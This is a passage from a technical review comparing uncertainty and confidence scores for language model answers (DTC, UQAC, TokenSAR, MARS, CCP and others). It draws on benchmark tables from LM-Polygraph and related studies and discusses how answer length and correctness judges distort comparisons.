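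Scores that multiply without normalising have the same problem. CCP multiplies one value for each content word in a claim, so claims with more content words tend to look more uncertain.

### Counting where two models disagree

Li and colleagues propose a different count, Divergent Token Confidence (DTC). A second, usually smaller model reads the finished reasoning, and at every position DTC compares the two models' probability distributions $P_t$ and $Q_t$ for the next token:

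$$\text{JSD}(P_t,Q_t)=H\!\left(\frac{P_t+Q_t}{2}\right)-\frac12H(P_t)-\frac12H(Q_t)$$

$H$ is entropy. This Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 bit when they have no token in common. A position is divergent if the value exceeds a threshold, which Li and colleagues set for each model family using 100 training problems from MATH. The thresholds are 0.50 for Qwen2.5, 0.60 for Qwen3 and 0.85 for Gemma 3.

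The count-only version gives a response with $m$ divergent tokens a confidence of $0.95-0.09m$, or 0.05 if $m$ is ten or more. The other version raises the response's mean token probability to the power $m+4$. A response with a mean of 0.95 scores 0.81 with no divergent tokens and 0.60 with six.

| Score, average of 32 settings | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised score | 39.3 | 73.8 |
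| Mean token probability | 42.4 | 72.7 |
| UQAC, chain score | 30.8 | 61.6 |
| UQAC's tokens, mean probability of the response | 23.6 | 66.7 |
| Confidence the model states when asked | 35.0 | 73.5 |
| DTC, count only | 13.0 | 75.3 |
| DTC, count and mean probability | 13.2 | 80.8 |

Unlike UQAC's count, the divergent-token count improves ranking as well as calibration, but its benefit depends on the problems. On MATH-500, the count-only version has an average AUROC of 81.9, against 68.5 for the length-normalised score. It does worse than the length-normalised score on the harder AIME problems, with 69.1 against 74.8 on AIME24 and 71.8 against 80.9 on AIME25. One likely reason is that the floor gives every response with ten or more divergent tokens the same confidence. Adding the mean probability separates these responses, and that version stays ahead of the length-normalised score on both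 AIME sets.

The calibration figures again come from balanced test sets, in which half the answers are correct. The models solved only 13% to 29% of the AIME24 problems, so confidence scores that match accuracy on a balanced set would be too high for the answers a user receives on those problems.

The method also works on answers from a closed model, by comparing two open models on the text. For DeepSeek-V3.2, Li and colleagues raised the model's stated confidence to the power $m+4$. This lowered ECE by 12 to 36 points but changed AUROC by no more than 2. The count mainly rescales the scores here, and a fixed power would again be the natural control.

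### The length of the reasoning

Two models have more places to disagree in a longer text, so the count of divergent tokens may partly measure length. Li and colleagues checked this for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500. Accuracy fell from at least 97% with no divergent tokens to between 24% and 29% with eleven or more. When they divided the count by the length of the reasoning and sorted responses into ten equal groups by the result, accuracy fell from a similar level to between 45% and 54%. This decline is smaller but still large, so length does not explain all of the original decline.

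Their comparison leaves out response length and the plain probability of the whole response, which was the best single-response score for ranking on MATH in the UQAC tests. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports AUROCs of 84 to 93 for output length alone on MATH-500 across eight models, though performance drops by 8 to 22 points on benchmarks the signal was not fitted to. In *Free Lunch Uncertainty* (2026), length alone reaches 68 to 85 on MATH-500 but only 48 to 63 on GSM8K. *U-Space* (2026) finds that the median wrong response is 1.3 to 4.8 times as long as the median right one on four benchmarks, though the two groups overlap considerably in length.

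These results show that any score that grows with the number of tokens starts with an advantage on such problems. They come from different models, so they don't show that length would match DTC. *Free Lunch Uncertainty* controls for length by comparing answers within four groups of similar length, and its score still beats the sequence probability there by 2 to 5 points.

### Selected tokens against the full text

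*CoT-UQ* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) selects reasoning tokens and normalises their weights, so the number of tokens has no direct effect on the score. The language model extracts keywords from each step of its own reasoning and rates their importance to the answer from 1 to 10. The confidence is the average keyword probability, weighted by these ratings. Across two Llama models and five datasets, this method has an average AUROC of 62.0, compared with 55.0 for the mean probability of the answer tokens and 55.5 for TokenSAR on the final answer. Both baselines score only the answer, so the gain could come from including the reasoning at all rather than from picking its keywords.

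*Recurrent Confidence Chain* (Mao and Venkat, 2026) compares UQAC with the average token probability over the full response. It tests Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B on Chinese college-entrance mathematics and on CLadder, a set of causal reasoning questions. UQAC has the lower ECE in all four settings, by 1 to 6 points. But its negative log-likelihood, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, is worse than the plain average's in three of the four. In those three it ranges from 0.73 to 2.27, which is worse than the 0.69 that a constant confidence of 50% would give if the logarithms are natural.

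Choosing tokens by their uncertainty rather than their connection to the answer gives no clearer advantage. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) scores only the least probable tokens of a response, by default the lowest 10%. Using the mean log-probability of the full text gives almost the same rankings (correlation 0.983). For generated code, *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) finds that a trained predictor does considerably worse with filters that favour high-entropy tokens than with one that keeps low-entropy tokens. A high-entropy token may only reflect a choice between equivalent ways of writing the code.

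UQAC excludes function words from its chain, so it may miss many of the uncertain tokens that determine the direction of mathematical reasoning. *Self-Reflective Generation at Test Time* (2025) collected the most uncertain tokens from two DeepSeek-R1 models and found mostly words such as "so", "but", "if" and "maybe", often where the model commits to a next step or changes direction. Some of these words are frequent in any text, though, and a raw count does not correct for that.

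## Shared benchmarks: whether the gains hold across models and datasets

The papers that introduced TokenSAR, MARS and CSL each used different models, prompts, baselines and correctness judges, so their gains are hard to compare. A shared benchmark avoids this problem by running many scores on the same answers. LM-Polygraph, from Vashurin and colleagues, compares more than two dozen scores on seven datasets. The scores include TokenSAR, SAR and CCP, but not MARS, CSL or LARS. Nobody from the SAR team took part, so the benchmark is an independent test of TokenSAR. It is less independent for CCP, because Fadeeva and several of her co-authors helped build the benchmark.

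### Question answering in LM-Polygraph

Vashurin and colleagues tested TokenSAR on two base models (models without instruction tuning), Stable LM 2 12B and Mistral 7B v0.2. The questions came from CoQA, TriviaQA, GSM8K and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions. Reference answers average three to four tokens on every dataset except GSM8K, where the worked solutions average 129 tokens.

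The benchmark marks answers on MMLU and GSM8K as correct or incorrect. For the other two datasets, it uses AlignScore, a model trained to grade how well one text supports another. The table gives PRR, apparently computed only until half the answers have been discarded. Each figure has a stated margin of 0.01.

| Model and score | CoQA | TriviaQA | MMLU | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
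| Stable LM, sequence probability | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Stable LM, perplexity | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Stable LM, TokenSAR | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Stable LM, CCP | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Stable LM, SentSAR | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Stable LM, SAR | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Mistral, sequence probability | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
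| Mistral, perplexity | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Mistral, TokenSAR | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Mistral, CCP | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Mistral, SentSAR | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Mistral, SAR | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

TokenSAR and perplexity have the same PRR, to two decimals, on three of the four datasets for both models. On TriviaQA, TokenSAR's PRR is 0.02 lower. TokenSAR has little to reweight in an answer of three or four tokens. GSM8K solutions are long, but their deletion weights should be nearly uniform, based on the formula discussed in the section on TokenSAR. The equal results on GSM8K fit that explanation, although two scores can have the same PRR with somewhat different rankings.

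Plain sequence probability has a higher average than either, but most of its lead comes from MMLU for Stable LM and from GSM8K for Mistral. On the other three datasets, the average difference between sequence probability and perplexity is about 0.01, with perplexity ahead for Stable LM and sequence probability ahead for Mistral. Perplexity also scores higher on GSM8K with Stable LM.

The MMLU gap is surprising because the expected reply is a single letter. If every reply had the same number of tokens, dividing by length could not change the ranking. Stable LM's replies must therefore have varied in length, and sequence probability may have scored better because it picked out badly formatted replies.

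The stronger baseline can differ between tests even on the same dataset. On CoQA, sequence probability beats perplexity for both models here, but Lin and colleagues found the opposite for all three of their models. A new method can therefore look better than it is if a paper reports only one of these baselines. Vashurin and colleagues criticise earlier work for leaving out sequence probability, which they found hard to beat on short outputs.

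CCP matches sequence probability's average for both models. Complete SAR matches that average for Mistral and comes close for Stable LM, but it needs several sampled answers. SAR's advantage over SentSAR comes mainly from GSM8K, where PRR rises from 0.19 to 0.40 for one model and from 0.26 to 0.50 for the other. The token weights made no difference to single answers on GSM8K, so nearly all of that improvement probably comes from the length normalisation that SAR also adds.

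A poor implementation could also explain a weak result, but the published formulas give no sign of one. The benchmark paper gives the same TokenSAR formula as Duan and colleagues, with the question included in both of the texts being compared. Its SentSAR formula also follows their definition. The code could still differ from the formulas, and LM-Polygraph's version of CSL does depart from the published method. LM-Polygraph's formula for semantic entropy also differs from the one Kuhn and colleagues used, because it weights each group of answers by its share of the samples instead of equally.

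### Translations and summaries

The same two models also translated French and German into English and wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles from a dataset called XSum. Vashurin and colleagues judged the translations with AlignScore and with COMET, a trained measure of translation quality. For summaries they used AlignScore and Rouge-L. These are the PRR values:

| Model and score | Summary, Rouge-L | Summary, AlignScore | French, COMET | French, AlignScore | German, COMET | German, AlignScore |
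|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable LM, sequence probability | −0.24 | −0.09 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Stable LM, perplexity | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Stable LM, TokenSAR | −0.01 | −0.45 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Stable LM, SAR | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Mistral, sequence probability | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Mistral, perplexity | −0.19 | −0.15 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
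| Mistral, TokenSAR | 0.06 | −0.36 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Mistral, SAR | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.18 |

On translation, TokenSAR and perplexity differ by at most 0.03. Sequence probability is the best of the three single-answer scores for Stable LM in all four translation columns and the worst for Mistral in all four. Both models have the same datasets, prompts and judges, so which plain score works better can depend on the model alone.

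The summaries produce much larger differences, in both directions, but they are weak evidence. Their average AlignScore is only 0.03 for Stable LM and 0.07 for Mistral, on a scale where 1 is best. Almost every summary was poor by that measure, which left very few good ones to identify. Neither model was given worked examples. It is also hard to explain why TokenSAR trails perplexity by 0.47 on summaries of about 30 tokens when the two nearly agree on translations of similar length.

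These separate results cast doubt on the earlier comparison by output length, in which sequence probability had a PRR of 0.54 on outputs of 86 to 138 characters and beat perplexity. Judging by the length of the references, most of these outputs are translations and summaries, but sequence probability's PRR under AlignScore is at most 0.12 on any of those tasks separately.

Pooling translations with summaries can produce the higher figure because the translations average 0.81 to 0.85 on AlignScore and the summaries less than 0.1. An uncertainty score then rates better if it assigns more uncertainty to summaries than to translations, even if it doesn't separate good translations from bad ones. So the reversal between the two plain scores may reflect the mix of tasks more than output length. TokenSAR's pooled figures stay within 0.01 of perplexity's in all seven length groups.

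### MARS and TokenSAR on the same answers

Yaldiz and colleagues directly compare how well the two methods detect errors, which the MARS paper does not do, because they used both as baselines for LARS. Their team includes Bakman and other developers of MARS, so their version of MARS is unlikely to be faulty. The table shows the change in AUROC points, averaged over five instruction-tuned models, when each method replaces the length-normalised score.

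| Dataset | MARS, Confidence | TokenSAR, Confidence | MARS, semantic entropy | TokenSAR, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | +2.5 | +5.0 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| Natural Questions | +0.8 | +2.5 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| WebQA | +0.1 | +1.4 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| GSM8K | −0.9 | +2.8 | 0.0 | +0.8 |

With Confidence, TokenSAR beats the length-normalised score in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, while MARS beats that score in 14. TokenSAR beats MARS in 16 and ties with it in one. Its lead over MARS is surprising after the Burj Khalifa example, but weights that look sensible to a reader do not necessarily detect more errors.

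MARS also gains less here than in its original tests, where it improved Confidence by 4.9 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 on WebQA. Much of the shortfall comes from the chat version of Llama 2 13B.

| Model, Confidence on TriviaQA | Length-normalised | MARS | TokenSAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.697 | 0.751 | 0.747 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.748 | 0.799 | 0.792 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.722 | 0.745 | 0.747 |
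| Gemma 7B | 0.628 | 0.638 | 0.688 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.655 | 0.641 | 0.728 |

MARS also falls below the length-normalised score for Llama 2 13B on the other three datasets, most clearly on GSM8K (0.562 against 0.615). The original MARS paper reported a gain of 5.8 points on TriviaQA for Llama 2 at this size. Without Llama 2 13B, the average gain would be 3.5 points on TriviaQA and still only about half a point on WebQA.

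Yaldiz and colleagues do not explain the failure. One possibility is that MARS picks the wrong phrase more often in this model's replies. MARS uses a sharp softmax that can give a single phrase about half of the total weight, so a wrong choice can badly distort the score. TokenSAR's weights are flatter, so the same mistake would affect its score less. Comparing the weights on right and wrong answers would test this explanation.

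The differences nearly disappear within semantic entropy, where MARS changes AUROC by at most 0.012 for any model and dataset, and TokenSAR by at most 0.018. These results do not support even the small average gain of 0.013 that the original MARS paper reported on TriviaQA.

A user who can generate several samples may not need token probabilities. The degree-matrix score measures how similar the sampled answers are. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, it beats semantic entropy with either kind of token weight for all five models. In LM-Polygraph, it also has the highest PRR on CoQA and TriviaQA for Stable LM and ties for the highest on both datasets for Mistral.

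### Short answers and full sentences

On TriviaQA, TokenSAR lowers PRR slightly in the LM-Polygraph benchmark but raises it substantially in the LARS tests, from an average of 0.457 to 0.549. The most likely reason for the difference is the form of the answers.

Vashurin and colleagues showed their base models five worked examples, and TriviaQA's reference answers average 4.3 tokens. Yaldiz and colleagues instead asked instruction-tuned models for one-sentence answers. TokenSAR can discount the filler words in a full sentence, but it has no filler to discount when the answer is just a name.

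Other results fit this explanation. Lin and colleagues, whose models often gave short answers, found almost no gain from TokenSAR on TriviaQA. In the original SAR paper, TokenSAR's lead over length-normalised entropy was larger for instruction-tuned models than for OPT and LLaMA.

The explanation is still unproven because the models and judges also differ between these tests. A proper test would have one model answer the same questions both ways, but none of the comparisons here does this.

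Answer style does not explain the GSM8K results either. TokenSAR gains 2.8 AUROC points for the instruction-tuned models but none in LM-Polygraph, although the reference solutions are long in both cases. The prompts may have produced solutions of different lengths, or the relevance weights may behave differently on instruction-tuned models' solutions.

### How a judge can reverse the ranking

A correctness judge can favour an uncertainty score if the judge's mistakes depend on something that also affects the score, such as answer length. The invented example below uses the usual form of Rouge-L, which combines the share of the answer found in the reference with the share of the reference found in the answer. As in the SAR paper, an answer counts as right if its Rouge-L exceeds 0.5. The four answers respond to different questions, and each word is one token.

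| Answer | Reference | Actually right | Rouge-L | Sequence probability | Length-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Shakespeare | William Shakespeare | yes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| It was written by William Shakespeare | William Shakespeare | yes | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Battle of Bosworth | Battle of Hastings | no | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Sydney | Canberra | no | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

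With the true labels, the length-normalised score has an AUROC of 0.75 and sequence probability has 0.50. Rouge-L marks the full sentence about Shakespeare as incorrect and the answer naming the wrong battle as correct. With those labels, sequence probability rises to 1.00 and the length-normalised score falls to 0.50, although the answers and their probabilities are the same. Sequence probability benefits because it and Rouge-L both penalise long answers.

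Changing the correctness metric can also erase the advantage of relevance weighting. SAR lost its lead on CoQA to plain predictive entropy when Duan and colleagues replaced Rouge-L with a sentence-similarity model. Similarly, on Mistral's summaries in LM-Polygraph, TokenSAR beats perplexity under Rouge-L (PRR of 0.06 against −0.19) but trails it under AlignScore (−0.36 against −0.15).

Vashurin and colleagues try to avoid two of these problems. They use PRR, which needs no cut-off such as 0.5. On question answering, they also use AlignScore to check whether the model's reply supports the reference answer, rather than the reverse. A reply can then contain an explanation or repeat the question without losing credit, as long as it includes the right answer.

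A trained judge can still be biased toward one kind of score. On Stable LM's translations, SAR beats the degree-matrix score under COMET, by 0.44 to 0.29 for French and 0.50 to 0.41 for German. Under AlignScore, the degree-matrix score beats SAR, by 0.21 to 0.09 for French and 0.31 to 0.15 for German. This version of the degree-matrix score uses an entailment model to compare translations. AlignScore makes a similar kind of judgement, so the two may share biases that have little to do with translation quality. Human ratings of a sample of the translations would help to decide between the judges.

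Which capable language model acts as judge seems to matter less, since CSL's lead barely changed when Lin and colleagues dropped one of their two judges. They tested this on short factual questions with reference answers, where judging is easiest.

### CCP with new labels

LM-Polygraph also retests CCP on its original task of finding unsupported claims in biographies. The models wrote new biographies of 100 people, and GPT-4 labelled each claim as supported, unsupported or unknown. Vashurin and colleagues discarded the unknown claims, which made up at most 8% of the claims for any model and language. People checked samples of 97 to 275 claims and found that GPT-4's labels were right for 98% of the English claims and 89% of the claims in each of the other languages. In the original English tests, FactScore's labels were right for about 77% of a sample.

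| Model and language | CCP | Sequence probability | Perplexity | P(true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, English | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Jais 13B, English | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Jais 13B, Arabic | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Vikhr 7B, Russian | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Yi 6B, Chinese | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

CCP again has the best AUROC, though it ties with P(true) on the Chinese claims. Its lead over sequence probability ranges from 0.03 to 0.13, with reported errors of 0.01 to 0.04. This result is more consistent than any TokenSAR result on the same benchmark, although the overlap between the two teams calls for some caution.

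For Mistral 7B, CCP's AUROC was 0.66 in the original paper and is 0.74 here. More accurate labels could explain the rise, because random labelling errors pull AUROC towards 0.5. But CCP's result for Jais 13B in English fell from 0.71 to 0.68, so better labels can't be the only difference. The biographies also changed.

CCP's flags are more useful for Mistral 7B than for Vicuna-13b, where its area under the precision-recall curve barely exceeded that of a random ranking. For Mistral 7B, CCP's area is 0.46 and sequence probability's is 0.33. A random ranking would score about 0.205, because 20.5% of the claims are unsupported.

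### Qwen3 and the effect of calibration measures

*The Origins of Stochasticity*, from June 2026, tests newer models and compares 16 scores on answers given without written reasoning. It uses small Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, and the much larger DeepSeek-V3. The results for Qwen3-1.7B on TriviaQA are below, in points. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better.

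| Score | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 67.6 ± 0.7 | 52.4 | 36.9 |
| Perplexity | 71.0 ± 0.8 | 73.9 | 69.4 |
| MARS | 71.7 ± 0.7 | 65.9 | 58.3 |

MARS ranks answers slightly better than perplexity does, but the difference is no larger than the stated errors. Both clearly rank answers better than sequence probability does. On the calibration measures, though, sequence probability is best and MARS second.

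A score can gain that calibration advantage with little ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The precision of scores that rank near chance suggests that Qwen3-1.7B answered only about 17% of these questions correctly, so almost any high confidence is too high. Sequence probability can never exceed the length-normalised score, so it is automatically less overconfident. As in the UQAC tests, a constant confidence would do better still. Set at 17%, it would give an ECE close to 0 and a Brier score of about 14.

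This affects the paper's overall ranking, which averages seven measures over the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models. Sequence probability ranks behind two scores based on agreement between samples, but above every other method that needs only one answer. In the example above, it leads MARS and perplexity on the three measures that concern calibration and trails both on the other four. Its high overall rank is therefore not good evidence that it detects errors better.

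On GSM8K, the same model got about 2% of the problems right when it had to answer without showing its working. AUROC was 47 for sequence probability and 39 for both MARS and perplexity, with errors of about 5 points. There were too few right answers to tell the methods apart.

It is unclear whether the MARS result in *The Origins of Stochasticity* uses one answer or several samples. The paper classes MARS as a single-answer method in its survey, but in its experiments lists it among the methods that use several samples. MARS improves semantic entropy much less than it improves Confidence, so the two set-ups could give different results.

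These results and the LARS tests together show no simple trend across generations of models. MARS gains 5.4 points over the length-normalised score on TriviaQA for the older Llama 2 7B and 5.1 for Llama 3 8B, but only 0.7 over perplexity for Qwen3-1.7B. It loses 1.4 points for Llama 2 13B, which is the same age as the 7B version. Differences in answer style and model size could easily hide any effect of age.

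### Altered questions, shuffled weights and larger models

A benchmark that uses the same protocol for every method can still miss problems that arise in use. In their study of thresholds, Bakman and colleagues (2025) note that LM-Polygraph does not test how reliably a user can choose a cut-off, whether scores remain reliable when the input changes, or whether combining scores helps. For long texts, it includes only methods designed for them. When Bakman and colleagues altered the inputs, they found inconsistent performance. They compare this with the findings of Mahaut and colleagues (2024), who paraphrased questions and translated them into other languages.

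None of the comparisons described here includes a control that shuffles the relevance weights among the tokens of an answer. Such a control matters little for question answering in LM-Polygraph, because TokenSAR does no better than equal weights there. It would be most informative for the instruction-tuned models on TriviaQA, where TokenSAR gains five points.

Even if shuffling removed that gain, the gain could still come from token position instead of meaning, as with CSL's attention heads. In full-sentence answers the name often comes last, so fixed weights that favour late tokens would be a useful control for TokenSAR and MARS too.

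The tests also provide little evidence about current frontier models. These benchmarks report TokenSAR results only for models with up to 13 billion parameters. LM-Polygraph tests GPT-4o-mini only with methods that use the generated text and not token probabilities. The only large model in the 2026 comparison is DeepSeek-V3, which is no longer at the frontier.
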